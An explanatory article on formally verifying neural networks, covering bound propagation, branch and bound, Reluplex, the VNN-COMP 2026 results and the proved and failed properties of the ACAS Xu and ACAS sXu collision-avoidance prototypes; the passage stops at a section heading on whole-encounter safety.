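# Formal certification of neural networks in collision avoidance, driving, computing infrastructure and finance

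## What does it mean to certify a neural network, and how is a proof obtained?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which a training program sets by fitting the function to examples. Formally certifying a network means proving mathematically, usually with the help of a program, that it has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Around 2010, researchers could do this only for networks with about twenty hidden units. They have since tried it on networks that keep aircraft apart, read traffic signs, schedule computing jobs, allocate resources in data centres and score borrowers.

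The usual alternative is testing, which means running the network on many inputs and checking the outputs. One failed test shows that the network lacks the property, but even a million passed tests do not show that it has the property, because quantities such as distance, speed or brightness vary continuously and untested values lie between any two tested ones. A grid with 100 values for each of five inputs already takes ten billion runs and still has gaps. Engineers can read hand-written code to see whether anything odd could happen in the gaps, but they cannot read a trained network's weights this way, and a slight change to an input can change the network's output completely. For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, engineers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) judged this insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour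 once neural networks replaced the system's stored table of actions.

"Certification" also has an older meaning, especially in aviation, where it refers to an authority's permission to use a system. A proof does not confer this regulatory approval. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a statement by the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace that safety-critical products need high-assurance verification methods to win approval, and that assessing the trained network's correctness and robustness is a crucial step in that process. On this view, a proof is evidence in an application for approval, and the authority may well ask for other evidence too.

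### What a specification states

Most of the work described here concerns ReLU networks. Such a network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In symbols, layer i computes

v_i = ReLU(W_i v_(i−1) + b_i),

where W_i holds the weights and b_i the constants. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. A neuron is active when its sum z is positive, and then it passes z on unchanged. It is inactive when z is negative, and then it outputs 0. Once somebody fixes which neurons are active, every step left in the calculation is linear, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The network is therefore a patchwork of linear pieces, and nearly every verification method exploits this.

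A specification is a statement of the form

for all x, if P(x) then Q(N(x)).

Here N is the network, P describes the allowed inputs, and Q describes the acceptable outputs. For example, P might require every pixel of an image to lie within 2/255 of its value in a given photograph, and Q might require the correct label to keep the highest score. A verifier is a program for proving or refuting the specification, usually by searching for an input x that satisfies P while N(x) violates Q. If it finds such an input, that input is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the specification is proved. It may also run out of time or precision and report "unknown".

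A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier gives false assurance while an incomplete one only wastes effort. Soundness is also harder to check from outside. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once on that input, but a reader told only that a property was "proved" has to trust the verifier. Soundness claims also usually assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, and *No Soundness in the Real World*, a 2025 paper on deployed networks, disputes that such guarantees carry over to the running software.

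Specifications differ in how much of the input range they cover. A local property concerns inputs near one example, such as a photograph or a sensor reading. The standard one is local robustness. A network is δ-locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. A global property concerns the whole input range. Katz and colleagues define a global form of robustness using two copies of the network, requiring that whenever their inputs differ by at most δ, each output differs by at most ε. They could prove it only for small networks, because the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs and the inputs may lie anywhere in the range. Many useful specifications fall in between and cover a region that an engineer has chosen, such as all situations in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

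Collins Aerospace contributed networks to the competition that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings. This one function has three different types of specification. The first two are local, applying only around a recorded example. One limits how much the estimate may change when between 2 and 16 of the inputs are perturbed by 5 to 40 per cent, and the other requires the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift in one direction. The third is an if-then rule that requires the estimate to lie in an expected range when certain inputs lie in given ranges.

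All of these are open-loop properties, since they concern one run of the network without the system it controls. A closed-loop property concerns the network and that system interacting over time, for example that a network controlling a car keeps a safe distance over some time horizon. Each output changes the next input, so proving a property of single decisions does not by itself show that the distance stays safe. One way to prove a closed-loop property is to add the equations of motion to the network as extra layers, then prove that every state in a certain safe set leads, after one step, to a state in the same set. A system that starts in the set then never leaves it. A competition benchmark called cersyve takes this approach for nine control tasks with two to six state variables each.

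### Bounding the output

A verifier cannot evaluate infinitely many inputs, but it can use bound propagation to compute limits that the network's values will not exceed. In the simplest version, the verifier starts with an interval for each input, computes the smallest and largest possible weighted sum for each neuron in the first layer, applies the ReLU to both values, and carries the resulting intervals to the next layer. If the output interval lies inside the acceptable region, the specification holds.

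Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The specification is y ≤ 0.6. The first neuron's output lies in [0, 1]. The second neuron's sum lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its output after the ReLU lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives y in [−0.5, 1]. The upper end exceeds 0.6, so these bounds don't prove the specification. They don't provide a counterexample either, because no input produces y = 1. That would require the first neuron to be at its maximum, which happens at x = 1, and the second to be at 0, which happens only when x ≤ 0.5. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same x.

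Inconclusive results like this are common. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that approximate methods are fast and sound but raise false alarms, while exact encodings of the network are complete but do not scale to large networks.

Better bounds keep track of how each value depends on the input. For this the verifier encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Suppose the sum z in a neuron can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Such a neuron is unstable, since it may be active or inactive depending on the input. Its output h then satisfies

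αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

for any slope α between 0 and 1. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this relaxation as the standard tool of current verifiers, which adjust α to make the final bound as tight as they can. Stable neurons need no relaxation, because a neuron that is always active is simply linear and one that is always inactive is zero.

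In the example, only the second neuron is unstable. The lower line gives ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ α(x − 0.5), so y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5). With α = 0, the right-hand side can be as large as 1, no better than before. With α = 1, the x cancels and the bound becomes y ≤ 0.5, which proves the specification. Any slope of at least 0.8 would also prove it. In a network with thousands of unstable neurons, however, the relaxation adds a little slack at each one, and often no choice of slopes removes enough slack to complete the proof.

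### Splitting the problem

When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier can divide the problem into smaller ones. In the example, it considers the second neuron's two cases separately.

- If the neuron is inactive, then x ≤ 0.5 and its output is 0, so y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If the neuron is active, then x ≥ 0.5 and its output is x − 0.5, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The two cases cover every allowed input, and y ≤ 0.5 in both, which proves y ≤ 0.6. The proof relies on substituting the linear formulas as well as on splitting the cases. Plain intervals would give only y ≤ 1 in the active case, because they would again treat the terms as if they varied independently.

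A verifier that uses only interval arithmetic could divide the input range instead. On a piece of [0.5, 1] with width w, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 0.5 + w, so five pieces of width 0.1 are enough to prove y ≤ 0.6 there. The specification y ≤ 0.5 is also true, but no number of pieces would prove it, because 0.5 + w always exceeds 0.5. Splitting the neuron proves both bounds equally easily. If the specification were y ≤ 0.4, the verifier could stop once it found a counterexample such as x = 0.45, where y = 0.45.

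The general procedure is called branch and bound, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives a compact account of it:

1. Compute bounds over the whole input region. If they satisfy the specification, stop with a proof.
2. Otherwise split the problem, either by dividing the input region or by fixing an unstable neuron as active in one branch and inactive in the other.
3. Compute bounds again in each branch. Drop the branches where the specification now holds, and keep splitting the rest.
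4. Stop with a proof when no branch remains, or with a counterexample as soon as one branch yields one.

Dividing the input works well when a network has few inputs. With ten pieces per input, a network with five inputs needs up to 100,000 regions, and one that takes an image with thousands of pixels would need far too many to check. Verifiers for large networks therefore mostly split neurons instead.

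When a verifier splits on a neuron in the toy example, the condition "the neuron is active" translates directly into x ≥ 0.5. Deep inside a network, the same condition describes a set of inputs with a complicated shape, and ordinary bound propagation cannot use it. A method called β-CROWN handles such conditions with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the branch where a neuron's sum z is at least 0, βz cannot be negative, so y ≤ y + βz, and any upper bound on y + βz is also an upper bound on y. The verifier searches for the β, and the slopes α, that give the tightest bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after these two sets of parameters. Each branch can be calculated independently, so a graphics processor can handle many at once.

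### How Reluplex postponed the splitting

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was the first method to bring proofs to networks of practical interest. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. When a value lies outside its permitted range, the algorithm moves it back and adjusts the others so that the equations still hold. It repeats this until every value is in range or it can show that no solution exists. Simplex cannot handle a ReLU, because max(0, z) is not linear. Splitting every ReLU into its two linear cases at the outset and running simplex on each combination would avoid this, but n ReLUs produce up to 2^n linear problems.

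Reluplex represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output. It allows their values to violate the ReLU relation temporarily, just as simplex allows a variable to be outside its bounds, and corrects the violation later. Katz and colleagues give a small example in which the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and ask whether any x in [0, 1] gives an output in [0.5, 1]. Reluplex proceeds as follows.

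1. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons' values, so the algorithm raises the value leaving the first neuron to 0.5.
3. The first pair now disagrees, with 0 entering and 0.5 leaving. The algorithm repairs it by raising the entering value to 0.5.
4. The entering value must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The sum entering the second neuron becomes −0.5, which agrees with the 0 that leaves it.

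Every condition now holds, so x = 0.5 is the answer, and the algorithm found it without splitting. It splits a neuron only after repeated attempts to repair it, and the published experiments set the threshold at five. As it runs, the algorithm also tightens the bounds on each variable, which often shows that a neuron is always active or always inactive. When the bounds contradict each other, the algorithm traces which earlier split caused the contradiction and can undo several splits at once.

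Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about networks with 300 ReLUs each, allowing four hours per query. CVC4 and Z3 answered none, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. All eight queries had a solution, so the comparison measures how fast the programs find a solution, not how fast they prove that none exists. Gurobi's logs show that it answered quickly when it could avoid splitting cases and ran out of time whenever it had to split.

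### Why proofs are expensive

Katz and colleagues also showed that the difficulty is no accident of their method. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. One half of this is easy to see, since running the network checks any proposed input quickly. For the other half they translated logical puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each clause has the form "a or b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for the variables so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

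1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n exactly when all the clauses hold. A few more ReLUs force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would thus be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and nobody knows an algorithm with that property. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original proof, repaired them, and showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

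In practice, splitting is what makes verification slow. Each split of a neuron turns one problem into two, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the result as a search tree that grows exponentially. Verifiers limit this growth by tightening the bounds again after each split. For a network with 300 ReLUs, the worst case is 2^300 branches, or about 10^90, but actual runs stay far below that. Katz and colleagues often observed that after they had split about a tenth of the neurons, the tightened bounds made it unnecessary to split the rest.

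The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how many neurons stay unstable over the region in question, and that number depends on the region as well as the network. At one of the points where Katz and colleagues tested local robustness, a proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built ReluSplitter, a tool that adds unstable neurons to a network without changing the function it computes, and the rewritten network is harder to verify.

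### Certified training

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training measures the network's error only at the examples themselves. Certified training runs bound propagation around each example and penalises the worst output that the bounds allow, which favours weights that keep the bounds tight. This reduces accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers in this way for the 2026 competition. One was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where ordinary training reaches well over 90 per cent accuracy. It labelled 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the label robust for 66.0 per cent when each pixel might change by 2/255. For changes of 8/255, the same design fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Verification could still be slow after certified training, and 2,994 of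 60,000 queries remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For a wider network at 2/255, the undecided share was 14.3 per cent. That is more than the gap of about six points between its certified accuracy and that of the narrower network, so it is unclear from these figures which of the two is more robust.

### What verifiers could do by 2026

The best evidence on the state of the tools comes from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranked seven tools. In July 2026 the ranking covered thirteen tools, which faced 3,618 queries on 553 networks. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect result lost 150, and "unknown" scored zero.

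α,β-CROWN won in both years. In the main track of 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Close behind, with 3,108 queries settled and no penalties, came vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, took third place. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools, as in the year before, combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without any splitting, suggests how much the second ingredient adds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner, but only 544 proofs. Part of that difference has other causes, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics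 processor and scored on fewer benchmarks.

The results on some of the benchmarks show how varied the properties have become, and how weakly difficulty follows size.

| What the specification requires | Parameters in the network | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| A safety certificate holds over a whole bounded state space | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
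| A text classifier gives reworded sentences the same class | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Predicted power-grid settings respect physical limits within a tolerance | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 98.6% |
| A small vision transformer keeps its label under pixel changes | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| A CIFAR-100 image classifier keeps its label under pixel changes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
| The image classifier VGG-16 keeps its label under pixel changes | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

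The figure of 138 million parameters is impressive but can mislead, because some of the VGG-16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons stable. A transformer less than a thousandth of the size proved much harder to verify. The designers of several benchmarks had also removed queries that simple methods could settle, so the percentages are not success rates for typical networks. Even the largest of these networks is far smaller than a current language model.

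The scores are weaker evidence of soundness than the heavy penalty suggests. For most queries nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if a competitor finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported a proof for all 200 queries, while the winner managed 123. The benchmark's designers had discarded the cases in which a standard attack finds a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT incurred penalties on two other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may be correct, but the competition has no way to check them. Two benchmarks address this weakness. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss, and SAT ReLU consists of logical puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks much as in the NP-completeness proof. Four tools solved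 all 100 of those puzzles. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

The specification language also changed in 2026. The first version of VNN-LIB, the format the competition uses, could describe only one network with one input and one output, so other problems needed workarounds. The designers of the power-grid benchmark had to build the physical equations into the network itself, because the format lacked sines and cosines. Others merged two networks into one before verification. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the file being verified is then no longer the file that runs in deployment. The old version also had no precise grammar, so different tools accepted different dialects.

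VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a specification to declare several networks and relate their inputs and outputs. Two declarations can refer to the same network, which is what a global property such as monotonicity needs:

for all x and x′, if x ≤ x′ then N(x) ≤ N(x′).

Two declarations can also refer to networks with the same structure but different weights, for example to check whether a network still behaves the same after retraining or compression to lower numerical precision. The verifier can then reuse the bounds from one copy when it analyses the other. A specification may also refer to values inside the network, and to networks with several inputs, such as an image and data about it. The specification must state the type of number it uses, and a user who accepts a proof about exact real numbers has to say so.

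Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format. Four benchmarks in the second track existed only in that format, and fewer tools could handle them. One of these relates pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, and α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its specifications and refuted 4. Another concerns the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its specifications.

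## What has been proved about single decisions of aircraft collision-avoidance networks?

The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex come from research on ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of an imminent collision and recommend a manoeuvre. Flight planning and air traffic control are supposed to keep aircraft apart long before that point. Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) that a collision-avoidance system is the last layer of protection and acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision.

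TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry today, follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in a straight line and, if they come too close, picks the mildest climb or descent that would keep the aircraft far enough apart. The rules are hard to improve because a small change to one can shift the collision risk and the number of false alarms in ways that are hard to predict. ACAS X replaces the rules with an optimisation. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next situations with stated probabilities. They assign penalties to near-collisions and needless alerts, and a program uses dynamic programming to compute the expected penalty of each action in each situation and stores the results in a lookup table. In flight, the system recommends the action with the lowest expected penalty.

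### From one table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version for large unmanned aircraft. The networks cover its horizontal logic, which takes seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the own aircraft's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the same line
- the own aircraft's speed
- the intruder's speed
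- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

A table over seven inputs is large even on a coarse grid. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) gives the grid for ACAS sXu, the sister system for small drones. It has 20 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles, 6 values for one speed and 12 for the other, 10 times and 5 previous advisories. That makes 121 million situations with five scores each, or about 2 gigabytes. The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers worried that approved avionics hardware would not have that much memory.

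They therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, and later replaced it with 45 smaller ones to make each lookup faster. Each network covers one combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each takes the remaining five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all. The 45 networks together fit in less than 3 megabytes.

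These 45 networks are an early research prototype, while the standardised system uses tables. According to Irfan and colleagues, ACAS sXu, "like other ACAS systems", decides by looking up numbers in a table, and the official table comes from the standards organisations ASTM and RTCA. The standardised ACAS Xu also issues vertical advisories, which the prototype networks do not cover. Papers on verification sometimes fail to distinguish the two systems. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), for example, describes ACAS Xu as networks due to be installed in more than 30,000 aircraft. A proof about the prototype is evidence about what such networks could offer, but it does not apply to any aircraft now flying with ACAS X.

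### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for the prototype. They wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turning advisories, give no other advisory in regions that should have only one, and do not advise strong turns while the aircraft are still far from losing vertical separation.

| No. | Requirement | Networks checked | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
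| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | In the same situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer, "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | Proved on all | 8 |
| 4 | The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | Proved on all | 3 |
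| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6 | If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
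| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is "strong left" even though the previous one was "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" (on a different network from property 6) | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Each requirement stands for a set of numeric ranges. Written out in feet, radians and feet per second, property 3 has the input condition

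1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06, relative heading ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder speed ≥ 960,

and the output condition that the score of "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a relative heading of 3.10 is almost exactly opposite.

Property 2 has the input condition

distance ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145, intruder speed ≤ 60,

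with no restriction on the two angles. Its output condition is that the score of "clear of conflict" is not the highest of the five.

In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the own aircraft at most about 22 feet sideways. The proof therefore rules out a gross error, an "all clear" immediately before a collision, but does not show whether the network warns early enough to help. It also covers only about one forty-millionth of the range that the five inputs span. Property 4 leaves more time, between three and nine seconds. In property 5, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and the aircraft have already lost vertical separation. Irfan and colleagues count anything closer than 500 feet when vertical separation is lost as a near mid-air collision, so by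 their definition avoidance has already failed.

All ten are open-loop properties, so none of them requires that following the advisories keeps the aircraft apart.

Property 8 produced the clearest practical result. Reluplex found an input for which the network gave an advisory other than the two permitted ones, while the lookup table gave a different advisory from the network's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said retraining would address it.

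Reluplex was also used to test local robustness at five arbitrary input points of one network. At three of the points, it proved that no change of up to 0.1 in the inputs alters the advisory. At the fourth, it found a change of 0.05 that does. At the fifth, the smallest change that alters the advisory is between 0.025 and 0.05. The acceptable limit would have to be set separately for each point, because an advisory isn't expected to stay the same close to the boundary where it should change.

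### From ten days to seconds

Reluplex needed about ten days of computing for the queries it settled. Property 1 alone took 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits across 41 networks. Property 4, which confines the inputs to a small region, took about five minutes per network. Property 7 covers every distance, angle and speed the network accepts, which helps explain why Reluplex ran out of time on it.

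Faster tools appeared within a year. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, which used bound propagation and divided the input range. It was on average 200 times faster than the solver-based tools of the time. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* introduced Neurify, which tightened the bounds further. In that paper's comparison, property 6 took Reluplex 220,331 seconds, ReluVal 47 and Neurify 1.5. The two newer tools also settled property 7, ReluVal in 9,240 seconds and Neurify in 564.

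By 2026 the problem set had become easy. The verification competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the others on one network each, for a total of 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The winner usually took less than three seconds. Some of the gain comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on graphics processors. But even SuperSimple, which uses neither a graphics processor nor splitting, settled 92.

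The competition report numbers the queries without saying which property each one concerns, but the totals and the pattern of answers fit an ordering by property and then by network. If the queries are in that order, property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex timed out, while property 7 is false, with a counterexample that α,β-CROWN found in 0.37 seconds. The network can therefore recommend a strong turn even when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds. Property 7 was meant to exclude such turns, which are needless but not necessarily dangerous.

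### Property 2 and the explanation for its failure

Property 2 requires only that "clear of conflict" not be the worst of the five advisories when the intruder is more than ten miles away and barely moving. It looks like the weakest of the ten requirements, but Reluplex reported counterexamples on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues checked.

They then judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and all 36 are used when that advisory was a turn. The system may therefore keep recommending the turn even if the intruder is far away. The designers of ACAS X made the previous advisory an input so that alerts would be consistent, which is sensible because a system that changed its advice every second would be hard to follow.

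This explanation is incomplete, however. A bias towards repeating the previous advisory explains why some turn scores better than "clear of conflict", but not why all four turns do, including a strong turn in the opposite direction to the previous one. If the queries are in the order described above, the 2026 competition results also show property 2 failing on five of the nine networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", where the bias should favour "clear of conflict". So a version of the property with an exception for repeated turns, the natural way to write the explanation into the specification, would also have failed.

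The specification itself has a weakness, because property 2 leaves the direction open and so includes cases in which the own aircraft is heading straight for the "distant" intruder. At 1,145 feet per second, about the speed of sound, it would arrive in 44 to 53 seconds, which is within the final minute in which a collision-avoidance system is meant to act. In some of these cases, a turn in either direction may be better than carrying on. An expert would have to examine the counterexamples to tell how many are of this kind. The study gives only the bias as its reason and does not compare the counterexamples with the lookup table, although it does so for property 8.

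The published count of 35 violations of property 2 was also too high. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* found that a rounding bug had led Reluplex to return false counterexamples on two networks that satisfy the property, which would leave 33 violations. The 2026 results suggest that the property fails on 34 of the original 36 networks and holds on two. These figures differ by one, but on either account at least one of the published violations was not real. Running the network once on the supposed counterexample would have exposed the error. In 2026, three tools still received penalties on the ACAS Xu queries, for incorrect results or for counterexamples they failed to supply.

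A counterexample shows that a network violates its specification, but somebody still has to decide which of the two is wrong. Katz and colleagues wrote property 2 for networks that already existed, and decided how to interpret the failures after seeing them. This is acceptable in research and can be a good way to discover what one wants from a system. Here it revealed a bias that they had not written into the property. It would be much weaker as evidence for an aviation authority, because a requirement that can be waived after a failure does not constrain the network. Writing down the corrected requirement and checking it too would have been stronger, but the study contains no revised property. The competition still uses the original, so tools continue to earn points for finding behaviour that Katz and colleagues consider acceptable.

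### Deriving the specifications from the table

For the small-drone system, Irfan and colleagues trained 50 networks, each with 150 ReLUs, on the table of an early ACAS sXu prototype. Together the networks occupy 792 kilobytes and give the same advisory as the table in 94.4 per cent of situations. The team also used the table to specify which advisory was correct in which region, instead of asking experts for a few general rules.

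1. Group neighbouring grid points for which the table gives the same advisory.
2. Cover each group with boxes that contain no grid point with a different advisory.
3. For each box, ask the verifier Marabou whether the network ever scores another advisory as well as, or better than, the expected one.
4. If it does, split the box into four and check the parts. Continue until each side of a part is down to 5 per cent of that input's full range, and then count the part as not robust.

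The result for each box is the share of its volume in which the network provably gives the expected advisory. This is more informative than a single pass-or-fail verdict, which would fail a very large box because of one small faulty region. Grouping the training points into boxes also reduces the work, since each network had more than 810,000 points but typically only about 71,000 boxes.

The team checked a random sample of about 1 per cent of the boxes for 45 of the networks, 36,375 boxes in total. It left out the other five networks because their table entries are always "clear of conflict", so a constant could replace them. The median proved share was 99.66 per cent. The share exceeded 95 per cent for 41 of the 45 networks but was only 67.03 per cent for the worst, and Marabou found counterexamples in all 45 networks.

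These percentages probably make the networks look more reliable than they are. The boxes leave out the strips between regions with different advisories, along with some other areas that the covering method misses. Nobody would expect robustness exactly on a boundary, but these strips are also where a network is most likely to err, by putting the boundary in the wrong place. The gap between 94.4 per cent agreement over all situations and 99.66 per cent inside the boxes suggests this, though the two figures measure different things. A smaller omission arises because the table describes positions by distance and angle, whereas these networks take coordinates along and across the flight path. The team approximated each curved region from the inside with straight lines, so every counterexample is genuine, but a proof does not cover the thin slivers at the edges.

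Irfan and colleagues concluded that robustness checks alone could not guarantee the safety of the networks, and went on to analyse whole encounters.

### A network without a table

Both prototypes learned from a table that could be used to determine the right advisory. Another research project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, examined a network trained to plan avoidance manoeuvres by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). This network had already flown in tests with two aircraft under a run-time assurance system, a separate safeguard that monitors a component whose behaviour engineers cannot fully predict.

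The researchers had no table to consult, so they wrote their requirements in terms of a minimum horizontal separation and the geometry of particular encounters, such as two aircraft meeting head-on or one overtaking the other. They then used Marabou to search for situations in which the aircraft are still safely apart but the network's chosen action could bring them too close. They also checked whether small changes in the inputs changed the action. The analysis found inputs that trigger unexpected actions even though the network had been through flight tests, which illustrates what testing can miss. However, the search covered only selected encounter types, so it is not a proof for all encounters.

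### What the authors of a specification had to know

The ACAS Xu networks became the usual benchmark for verifiers largely because their specifications are easy to state. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that runs several verifiers, attributes this to the small number of inputs and their clear meaning. Every input is a physical quantity, so one engineer can turn "straight ahead" into a range of angles and another can dispute the range. The networks work with rescaled numbers, so the specification must be rescaled too, and a mistake at this step would produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. In CAISAR's version of property 1, for example, the distance of 55,947.691 feet becomes 0.6 and the score limit of 1,500 becomes about 3.99.

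Even when the inputs are clear, somebody has to know which advisory is wrong in which situation. Katz and colleagues checked properties 3 and 4 on only 42 of the 45 networks, leaving out the three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft had at least 60 seconds before losing vertical separation. They give no reason, but presumably an intruder straight ahead is no cause for a turn if it is also far above or below. The competition checks both properties on all 45 networks. If its queries follow the order described earlier, the only networks that fail are the three that Katz and colleagues left out.

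## Do the collision-avoidance networks keep aircraft apart over a whole encounter?

An encounter between two aircraft can last a minute or more, and a collision-avoidance network gives a new advisory about every second. If a network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right", each advisory might be defensible on its own, but together they could send the aircraft almost straight into the intruder. For this reason, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) regard properties like the ten that Katz and colleagues checked as sanity checks, not as guarantees of safety.

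A closed-loop specification needs several things that a specification of single decisions can do without:

- a model of how the aircraft move, such as flight at constant speed with a given turn rate
- the starting states, for example every situation in which the intruder is just coming into range
- the unsafe states, usually a near mid-air collision ("collision" for short), which means less than 500 feet of horizontal separation at the same altitude, or within 100 feet of it
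- assumptions about sensor errors, how promptly and exactly the pilot complies, and how the intruder may manoeuvre

A proof must then show that no starting state leads to an unsafe state as long as the assumptions hold. Stricter assumptions make the proof easier but leave out more of what happens in the air. Some assumptions are unavoidable. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder with as much control authority as the own aircraft, because the intruder could chase the own aircraft into a collision.

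### Turning the encounter back into single decisions

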